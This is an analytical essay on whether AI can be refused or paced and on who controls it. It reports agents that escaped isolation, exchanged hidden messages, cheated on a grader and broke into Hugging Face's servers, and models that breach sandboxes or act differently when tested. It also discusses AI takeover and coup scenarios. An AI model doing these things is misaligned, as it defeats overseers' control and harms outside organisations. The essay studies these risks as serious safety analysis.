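In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago objects that a company certain of the outcome would not need to persuade engineers to help. Drago also has a product to sell, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to work for individual users. His objection does not refute the claim that the technology will arrive, because Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want it to arrive sooner. But it does show that they think people can influence the timing.

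### Inventors who had the same idea

Barnett and colleagues' first kind of evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that such multiple discoveries are the norm in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

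The technology writer Kevin Kelly collected many more cases in *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, 46% said someone else had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16% said at least three times. The true rate may be higher, because researchers often drop a project when they learn someone else is ahead.

This is good evidence that few inventors are indispensable, but weaker evidence about when inventions arrive. If Bell had never lived, people would still have had telephones. Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton counted how many people had made each of 1,546 inventions and discoveries. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kelly takes this to mean that inventors are more or less interchangeable. But a Poisson distribution also includes counts of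 zero. If each possible invention had one inventor on average, two or more people would make 26% of them, one person would make 37%, and nobody would make the remaining 37% during that period. Someone might make those later, but not on a fixed schedule.

A list of inventions also leaves out technologies that were possible but never invented. Others were invented long after they became possible. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001), the economic historian Joel Mokyr notes that wheelbarrows and spectacles appeared only in the Middle Ages, and barbed wire and anaesthesia only in the nineteenth century, although earlier societies had the technical means to make such things. Barnett and colleagues instead cite GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like it became available around 2020, but one short delay does not show that inventions generally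 arrive soon after they become possible.

Mokyr thinks that listing simultaneous inventions doesn't settle whether a technology was inevitable, because the inventors may have relied on the same earlier knowledge. Hall and Héroult could both smelt aluminium with electricity because they had inherited the same chemistry and physics. Someone else would have made a light bulb if Edison had not, but Mokyr doubts that anyone would have if the West had never discovered electricity. He argues that history could have gone differently at three points: people may not acquire the necessary knowledge, may not turn it into a technique, or may not choose to use that technique.

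His claim that a world without the West would probably never have had computers or antibiotics is impossible to test. It also matters less for AI, because people already have much of the knowledge they need to build it. A society that wanted to refuse AI would have to do so at Mokyr's third point, when people choose what to use. Simultaneous inventions such as the telephone and cheap aluminium are weak evidence about that choice. Nobody was trying to prevent them, so we cannot tell from these cases whether a determined attempt would have failed.

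Kelly himself thinks only the general idea of an invention is inevitable. At least 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, shapes and voltages. During the Second World War, six teams working in secret in four countries independently found the same formula for calculating whether a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself. The discovery was almost certain to happen, but the teams used it differently. Four largely ignored it as mere theory. Two used it in their experiments, and one of those built the bomb.

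### Civilisations that developed apart

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with one another. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, monarchs, bureaucracies, stone monuments and streets laid out in a grid. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Some of the parallels are looser than they appear. Both peoples used the number zero, but Spain had learned it from the Arab world, which had learned it from India. Zero is still a parallel between the Old World and the New.

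For a more systematic comparison, Kelly and a statistician used 53 prehistoric innovations catalogued by the archaeologist John Troeng. People had made all 53 independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia. The order in which the innovations appeared in these regions had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The correlation was 0.85 when they added the Americas, where people had made 22 of the 53.

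These correlations are high, but they compare the order of only those innovations that at least three regions shared, so they do not measure how often regions arrive at the same technologies. Some of the order is also unavoidable, since nobody can make an axe before learning to make a blade. The figures support a rough sequence for early technology, but they cannot show that every society would eventually use everything on the list.

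Drago's best counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that separate civilisations developed. People in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but did not use carts. The Maya built a causeway more than sixty miles long without using wheeled vehicles on it. The region had no large animals to pull a cart, but Drago points out that people could have pushed barrows. He also mentions the Incas, who loaded goods onto llamas' backs.

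The wheel shows that a society can know about a useful device and do without it for centuries, but not that anyone considered carts and decided against them. The Aztecs had no neighbours who gained an advantage from using carts, which fits Dafoe's theory that groups can ignore a technology until a rival benefits from it.

In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, who studies the history and governance of technology, rejects the usual reasons for dismissing such examples as not modern. These are that the society left no great monuments, lost to its neighbours, or contributed nothing to the Industrial Revolution. It is circular to count only societies with writing, roads and armies as civilisations and then say that all civilisations developed them. Monuments are a poor test because they may not survive. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers in what is now Peshawar that were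 taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down.

Maas therefore wants historians to include evidence from many kinds of society, while accepting that recent ones may be more informative. This would give a fairer picture of how many forms technology can take. But ancient Mexico had no patent offices, multinational companies or nuclear-armed rivals, so its history is weaker evidence about whether a modern state could refuse AI.

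### Choosing a different path

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have restricted some technologies, such as nuclear power in the United States. They say restricting nuclear power was easy because coal, oil and gas could do the same job at a similar cost. Their claim is limited to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", which they think people may delay or regulate but cannot prevent.

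Drago replies that people can create the substitute. Solar power once cost far more than power from fossil fuels. Governments subsidised it, manufacturers got better at making panels as they made more of them, and the price fell until solar power could compete. Drago wants investors and engineers to do the same for AI that helps people work, and for powerful systems that each do one narrow job, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

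The comparison with solar panels is encouraging, but solar panels supply the same electricity as other power sources, whereas AI assistants may be worse than AI that replaces workers. Barnett and colleagues argue that a tool for workers will always be worse than a full replacement because it still needs the worker. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a company could send a thousand robots to a thousand rooms. Drago answered in 2025 that agents were still unreliable, while tools for workers were already useful. That part of his answer is weaker now that AI writes most of the code at the leading developers. He still has a good argument that people would pay for tools that kept them employed, at least while they had wages to spend.

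Drago also believes that choices brought modern AI forward by decades. Google published the design of the transformer, which today's language models are based on; donors backed OpenAI when it was a nonprofit; and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. These decisions probably sped up AI development, but "decades" is a guess, and other researchers had access to the same ideas and increasingly cheap chips.

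He calls the Mechanize argument unfalsifiable because its supporters can say a technology offered a decisive advantage if people develop it, and that it did not if people refuse it. Avoiding this requires judging the advantage without looking at whether people developed the technology.

Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects instead to Barnett and colleagues' assumption that humanity will stay as uncoordinated as it is now, because people could learn to make choices together on a larger scale. New institutions have previously changed what countries can agree on, as the treaty that protected the ozone layer shows. But institutions develop slowly, and AI may not leave people enough time to build them.

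### How much competition speeds things up

Competition between states is the main reason to expect that attempts to refuse a technology will fail. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad measured its effect on how fast countries adopted new technology. They used records of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and year, they calculated the growth in units per person, leaving out technologies once they became outdated.

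They reasoned that states have more to fear when many countries have similar power than when a few dominate. To measure this, they took each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel, and averaged the six. If πᵢ is the resulting share of state i and n is the number of states, then

concentration = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

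The result is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. Over the period it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

When power was less concentrated, countries adopted technology faster. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, at 0.24 instead of 0.28, the use of a technology grew by an average of 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. Over twenty years, use would grow about threefold at the faster rate and about 2.3-fold at the slower one. The effect was about 20% larger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign enemy.

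The Swedish parliament rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts to build them failed. Some opponents thought railways might spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry. The Crimean War, which began in 1853, made Europeans feel less secure. Supporters now compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay for them. By the early 1870s, the state was spending almost 15% of its revenue on building railways.

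The study has about 82,500 observations, but all the countries share one concentration figure each year. That leaves fewer than 190 yearly figures, most of them close to the previous year's. Milner and Solstad found the same relationship when they analysed yearly world averages. They also found that changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. This makes it less likely that the relationship arose because new technology changed the balance of power, though something else could have influenced both.

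The result supports Dafoe's theory, but it gives less support to the idea that nobody can refuse a technology, because the study is about how fast countries adopted existing inventions, not whether people invented them. Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the pace of invention for these twenty technologies. Their estimate also implies that adoption would continue at about 2.9% a year if concentration were one standard deviation above average, so less rivalry would slow the spread of a useful technology but would not stop it by itself.

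### Four attempts at restraint

Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that many people at the time thought inevitable. Four well-known attempts at restraint had very different results.

| Technology | Advantage given up | Substitutes | How others could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
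| Nuclear weapons | Protection against a stronger enemy | A nuclear-armed ally | Inspect plants, track uranium and plutonium, detect tests | Nine states had them in 2025 |
| Human cloning | A genetic copy of a person, useful to few | Fertility treatment, adoption | Hard to watch every clinic, but DNA can identify a clone | No confirmed case |
| Strong encryption | Private messages, safe online payments | Weak encryption, or keys the government can obtain | Practically impossible | Restraint failed |
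| Biological weapons | A cheap way to kill many people | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Very hard, since vaccine makers use similar equipment | Most states gave them up, but the Soviet Union cheated |

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test, because no other weapon could replace them and many countries built them. Yet in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later nine did. Sweden gave up its weapons research in the 1960s. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to end their programmes. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

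Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Milner and Solstad cite research showing that the two strongest powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, cooperated during the Cold War to keep the weapons rare. They suggest that a few dominant states can restrict a technology more easily than many equally powerful ones, which have more reason to sell it to one another's enemies.

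Restraint over nuclear weapons has had limits. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia and other states, and Russia later invaded. Most importantly, the treaty came more than twenty years after the first bomb. States have been fairly successful at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but they did not prevent the weapons from being invented.

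**Human cloning.** Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had needed 277 attempts to produce one healthy lamb, so trying the same with people would have meant many failed pregnancies and perhaps sick children. Many countries banned human cloning. The United Nations called for a ban in 2005, but its call was not binding, and the United States never passed a federal law against the practice. Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in 2018, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

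Barnett and colleagues admit that the ban on human cloning looks like a real counterexample. They reply that if a country cloned its most talented people, it would wait decades for any benefit, so a single generation of restraint proves little. That is a fair reply, but it also makes cloning weak evidence about a technology that could bring benefits within months. Still, low demand does not fully explain the ban. Some infertile or bereaved people would have wanted a clone, and doctors could have become famous, but most scientists thought the procedure was wrong and dangerous.

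**Strong encryption.** In the early 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. It also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers, but in the best-known case, it investigated the programmer Philip Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program spread abroad and never charged him.

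Supporters of the program also published its code as a book, which they could legally export, and people abroad scanned it back into computers. American companies could export only weak encryption, so they lost sales to foreign competitors. In 1995, a French researcher took eight days to break the encryption in an export version of the Netscape browser. Few people bought Clipper phones, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the export restrictions.

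The attempt to restrict encryption is the clearest failure of the four. Anyone could copy the software at almost no cost, buyers benefited immediately, and no inspector could search every computer in the world. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that rules can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. Encryption fits this well, although nuclear weapons show that an existing technology can also spread slowly when it requires rare materials and large factories.

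President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and a treaty opened for signature in 1972 banned the weapons altogether. More than 180 countries have joined it. The United States gave up relatively little, because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that releases them, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Cheap biological weapons would also have helped poorer enemies more than they helped the United States.

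The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia's president did not acknowledge the military's role until 1992. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared that they would expose its companies' secrets.

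No government now openly claims to have biological weapons, so the treaty has at least made them disreputable. But a ban without inspections can fail. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons and was able to violate the treaty for years, while countries that saw little use for them complied.

### What AI has in common with them

Four cases are too few to separate one cause from another, but some patterns are clear. People can give up a technology quite easily if it offers them little, as with cloning. If it offers a lot, they need another way to get what they want and some assurance that rivals are not cheating. Alliances and inspections often gave non-nuclear states both. Users of encryption had no good substitute, and governments could not check whether people were using it.

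AI is hard to turn down because companies and governments expect large economic and military advantages from it, and they would not have to wait a generation for them, as they would with cloning. AI also has many harmless uses. A country that gave up biological weapons could still make vaccines, but giving up advanced AI entirely would mean losing its help with medicine, science and office work.

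One important feature AI does share with germs is that it can harm whoever uses it. A developer that cannot control its own system has a selfish reason to hold back, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. That reason lasts only until the developer believes it has solved the problem.

Checking would be easier while a model is being trained than after it is released or stolen. Training a frontier model takes large data centres and advanced chips from a few suppliers, which makes it more like enriching uranium than writing an encryption program. Once a developer publishes a trained model or a thief steals it, people can copy it as easily as Zimmermann's program. The chance of restraining a dangerous model is therefore much better before its release, and it will shrink if training becomes cheap enough to do on ordinary hardware.

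Refusing one form of AI may also be more realistic than refusing all of it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members run nuclear reactors but bars most of them from having bombs. Governments could allow AI that advises doctors but forbid systems that improve themselves without human supervision. The proposals to pace AI would need a line like this, and inspectors would need a way to tell when a developer had crossed it. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5%, while a bomb usually needs about 90%. But developers can train permitted and forbidden models on the same chips, and nobody yet has an equally simple measurement that distinguishes the two kinds of model.

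## Does the split between short term and long term hold?

Rules about who may have AI are of little use if those who have it cannot control it. In 2014, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek expected AI's short-term impact to depend on who controlled it, and treated whether it could be controlled at all as a long-term problem. But developers were already having trouble controlling their systems by 2026, and there are good reasons to think that who controls AI could matter for centuries.

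### The Hugging Face breach

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It meant to keep many of their agents away from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages anyway. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the company resumed its tests.

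In one of those tests, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks soon began exchanging messages again and looked for solutions on other companies' systems. From 11 July, they took control of dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to attack a real company.

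The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had the right answers from cheating, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found them. One agent paused because it thought the attack was unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI apparently did not know until then that its agents had broken into another company (Forlini, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, 2026). On 19 July, OpenAI traced an alert about unusual activity on its own network to the agents. It began shutting down the tests and, two days later, publicly accepted responsibility.

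Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI quarantined the main model involved and paused some training. It now monitors all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

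OpenAI could still shut the agents down, and did, so this was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term. But by Chin and colleagues' definition, OpenAI had lost control over one of its goals, keeping the agents isolated. For eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI did not know what they were doing and so did not stop them. Axios reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a much worse possibility, in which agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Ending one company's tests would not stop such agents.

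The breach also resulted from choices people at OpenAI made. The company already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what had gone wrong. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software setup that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the monitored activity. Whether a system is under control therefore depends partly on who runs it and how much computing power they are willing to devote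 to monitoring it.

### Are newer models easier to control?

Every major AI laboratory had reported recent cyber incidents by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In all four, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly given the model access.

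The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test, so it is harder to blame what happened on a mistaken connection. The model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's usual cyber safeguards were off at the time.

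Later models did better in tests of a similar temptation. Anthropic gave its models routine tasks inside deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

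Models reach outside their sandbox more often than they misuse what they find there. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) report that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of scenarios designed to tempt them. Simple precautions, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced these escapes by up to 96%.

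The drop from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that developers can make models more obedient. But if a model had a 3.1% chance of breaking the rules in each of 100 separate scenarios, it would have about a 96% chance of doing so at least once. Ordinary work is less likely to prompt rule-breaking, so the real rate should be lower, but companies run far more than 100 tasks.

Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In a separate set of audits, Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that it thought it was being tested and that this influenced a real choice. It found strong signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour or in which direction, which cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Some of the improvement in the sandbox might therefore disappear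 outside it.

These results concern present-day models, whereas the 2014 article was mainly about the danger of machines that could outwit people in general. Success in controlling present-day models does not guarantee success with such machines. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Controlling AI is already a practical problem and may become much harder.

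### Two problems with agents

The other half of the 2014 claim was about who controls AI. In *Superintelligence*, published the same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two relationships in which control could fail. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the book, calls both of them principal-agent problems, the economist's term for relying on an agent who may not do what you want. A sponsor, such as a government or an investor, needs its developers to carry out its wishes, and the developers need their AI system to carry out theirs.

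Bostrom thought the sponsor could use ordinary management methods, such as careful hiring and supervision. He thought the developers would need new methods, because a sufficiently clever system might behave well during tests so that people would release it. In a commentary for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, the philosopher John Danaher also treats the developers' problem as unique.

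The Hugging Face breach involved failures in both relationships. The agents did things their developers had not intended, and a warning one team noticed in May did not reach the people who needed it in July. In the imagined coup by the director of a national AI project, the developer's AI obeys him perfectly, but he betrays the government that hired him. Better technical control over the AI would make his coup more likely to succeed.

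Even if developers obey their sponsor and the AI obeys its developers, everyone else has to live with what the sponsor wants. Solving the technical problem of getting AI to obey its developers therefore makes it more important who is in charge.

### How long could one group's aims last?

Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse. *What is lock-in* collects definitions of the term. One counts any feature of the world as locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. Another, from the physicist Jess Riedel, describes a world with a single highest authority, based on advanced AI, whose values never change. The first definition is broader and also covers a world that nobody rules, such as one in which people have permanently lost their influence to competition.

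In the past, rulers died and their heirs often pursued different aims. Soldiers and officials changed sides, and foreign armies invaded. AI could weaken each of these limits on a ruler's power. A ruler could order AI systems to pursue his aims after his death and to check one another for changes in their goals. Automated soldiers might never desert him, and a government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

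A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI reduced the yearly risk to 0.1%, the regime would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century and an even chance of lasting almost 700 years. The aims of whoever first took control could still affect people born centuries from now.

Holden Karnofsky once made a much bolder claim about lock-in, arguing that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists this among the weakest parts of his argument and admits his main treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy". A ruler might change his mind, and unforeseen events could make even a careful regime fail. The yearly risk in the example is a guess, and nobody has data on regimes run by AI. But a regime would need to last only a few generations for the question of who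 controls AI to matter beyond the short term.

### Who decides in each case?

Putting together the possible answers to the two questions from 2014 gives four cases.

| Can people control the AI? | How is power shared among people? | Who decides the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Concentrated | The small group in charge, perhaps for generations |
| Yes | Dispersed | Many people, if they can make agreements and enforce them; otherwise no one |
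| No | Concentrated | AI systems, if they pursue goals of their own; otherwise no one, even if a ruler appears to be in charge |
| No | Dispersed | One or more AI systems, if they pursue goals of their own; otherwise no one |

Even if people control every machine, they may be unable to control the overall result. Suppose two rival governments each have military AI that obeys them perfectly, and each orders its AI to keep its forces 10% larger than the other's. Both forces start at size 100. One expands to 110, the other responds with 121, and after twenty moves in total the larger force has reached about 673. Both AI systems have followed their orders, but neither government is safer, and both have paid for forces more than six times their original size.

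Either government could cancel its order, but it would then fall behind the other. More obedient AI would not help them, but a treaty with inspections might. People have sometimes made such agreements, so dispersed power does not always lead to drift. It also leaves more people able to object when things go badly.

In the two cases where people cannot control the AI, its nominal owner has much less influence over the result. But the owner's earlier decisions about speed and monitoring still matter, so who controls AI now can affect whether anyone is able to control it later.

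### Would people or AI be worse rulers?

Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note, tentatively disputes the common assumption that a human dictator would be better than a machine. He observes that today's models are mostly kind, patient and honest, while people often fall short of their own moral standards. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty when they helped people survive and reproduce, whereas developers try to reward only good behaviour and can watch an AI system much more closely than any society watches its members.

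But the comparison should be between the people and the AI systems that would actually seize power, and these are unlikely to be typical. Davidson thinks that AI values are better on average but much more uncertain. An invented example shows how the AI systems that seize power could then be worse than the people who do. Suppose that, on a scale where higher is better, human values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and AI values have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a bell curve and only those below −2 seize power, the average human who seizes power scores about −2.4 and the average AI system that does so scores about −3.6.

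Davidson adds that bad aims may not be the main reason for a takeover. A system with good aims might seize power to achieve them if it does not respect the law or other people's freedom. If good aims made a takeover neither more nor less likely, the averages in the example would stay at 1 for AI and 0 for humans, and AI would again look better.

Human usurpers are probably unusual too. Davidson expects many of them to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. He also worries that some would be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in AI. A secure and very rich ruler would have less reason to mistreat people, but that would not restrain someone who enjoyed mistreating them. Davidson also expects AI rulers to make fewer catastrophic mistakes, though a human ruler who took good AI advice could avoid the same mistakes.

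His best counterargument to his own view is that future models may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward results instead of kindness. Such models might fill the future with things that people would find worthless, even without wishing to hurt anyone. The Hugging Face breach makes this concern more serious, because OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced it. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but this is only partly reassuring because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need malice to do so.

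A human ruler would probably want at least some people to survive, and most humans value friendship, love and pleasure. Nobody can be nearly as sure that an unfamiliar machine would share these preferences. One reader replied to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong that several people there had already concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The reader also pointed out that the title includes the word "might". The evidence is too thin to rank the two with any confidence.

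A coup by a person using AI and a takeover by the AI itself may also be hard to tell apart. Someone planning a coup with AI could not easily ask other people to check the AI, because most of them would oppose the coup. He would have to give it weapons, secrets and authority while removing the people who might notice it misbehaving. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power and keep him as a figurehead for as long as he was useful, perhaps because foreign governments preferred to deal with a person, and he might still believe he was in charge.

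This weakens one argument for preferring a human takeover, that a dictator could end the race to build dangerous AI. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it. Let p be the chance of an AI takeover without the coup, and q the chance that the plotter's AI betrays him. The expected loss from a successful coup is q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.9q. If p is 20%, the coup has the lower expected loss only if q is below about 11%. But p and q are likely to rise together, because both depend on how trustworthy AI is, so a risk of AI takeover high enough to justify the coup is also a reason to doubt the plotter's AI. The calculation also assumes that the coup would end the race abroad and that a human takeover would destroy only a tenth of the future's value. Davidson's argument gives reasons to doubt the second assumption.

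### A better version of the claim

The 2014 sentence can fairly be read to mean that who controls AI matters only if somebody can control it. That is true regardless of when machines become hard to control. The mistake is to tie one question to the short term and the other to the long term. It would be more defensible to say that the impact of AI depends, in both periods, on how well people can control it, who those people are, and whether they can steer its combined effects.

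Time still matters because more capable systems can do more harm and may be harder to stop. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers within weeks of the breach, but a society might not recover from a similar failure in its army or power grid. A regime could also do lasting harm by using obedient AI to make itself nearly impossible to remove.

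## Does guarding against one kind of loss worsen another?

An AI system that always obeyed its owner would not escape its owner's control, but it would be very useful to a dictator. Many proposed remedies likewise reduce one risk while increasing another. Five of them dominate the debate, and each has different effects on the risks of rule by a small group, escape by AI systems, and drift that nobody chooses.

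### A single project

Developers in a race take fewer precautions, and one way to end the race is to have only one developer. A government could merge its country's AI companies into a national project, or several governments could run an international one. Such a project could spend an extra year on safety without losing customers to a rival.

Having a single project would also leave fewer places where an accident could start. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance each year of letting a dangerous system escape, independently of the others. With ten developers, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18% a year. The figure for a single project might be below 2% because it would be less rushed, or above 2% because it would have no competitors to notice its mistakes.

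Nick Bostrom calls the extreme version a singleton, which he defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Because nobody could compete with it, a singleton could halt an arms race or a slow drift that no country could halt alone. But if it made a terrible mistake or a tyrant took it over, nobody outside would be strong enough to put things right.

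A national project falls well short of that. Other countries might speed up in response, and banks, armies and retailers would still feel pressure to hand work to the AI it produced. Davidson and colleagues consider an AI-enabled coup significantly more likely if only one project develops frontier AI. They add that whoever staged a coup in the leading country might go on to dominate the rest of the world. They advise governments not to centralise AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

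An international project would make it harder for one leader to take over, but it would be much harder to set up. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take charge of the world's most dangerous nuclear facilities. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the controls were working, the Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first, and the talks failed. A country with a lead in AI would likewise have to decide whether to give up that lead before it could trust the inspectors.

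### Many developers and open weights

Governments could instead encourage AI to spread as widely as possible. When several companies have similarly capable AI, it is harder for any one company's leader to seize power. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. They spread power further, because a hospital or a small country can run its own copy and no supplier can cut off its access.

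However, spreading AI makes mistakes harder to undo. OpenAI was running the tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it could end them. If thousands of people had been running copies of the same model, no single company could have stopped them all. People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models for this reason.

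Having many developers also makes it harder to agree on a slower pace, since fifty companies would have more trouble making and checking an agreement than five would. It does little to stop drift either. A firm that runs its own model depends less on any one supplier, but its rivals can get cheap AI just as easily, so the pressure to automate remains.

### Rules and a slower pace

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes pacing AI from pausing it. Leicht describes pacing as choosing how fast AI develops, going faster when security and resilience are good and slower when progress would overwhelm institutions. He complains that nobody knows how this would work in practice, so supporters can promise benefits pacing might not bring and opponents can attack things nobody has proposed.

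Dario Amodei's November essay offers a mechanism. Amodei wants legislation based on five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks of every frontier model, including those they use only internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government can block a release or a training run.
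3. Outside evaluators work inside each company, as Amodei had already proposed in September.
4. A developer waits, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.
5. A qualified agency blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without safety and security measures to match.

In *AI*, a newsletter post for investors, Parekh (2026) compares the evaluators to examiners who work inside banks. He thinks the powers to block training and enforce capability levels would together come close to a licence to train.

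The waiting period is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. If a developer takes 90 days to build each model and needs that model's help to build the next, a 90-day wait would double the cycle to 180 days. If AI later cut the building time to 10 days, the cycle would still take 100 days. However fast building became, the wait would limit the developer to about four generations a year. But it would not limit how much each generation improved, and developers could still use older models for research during the wait.

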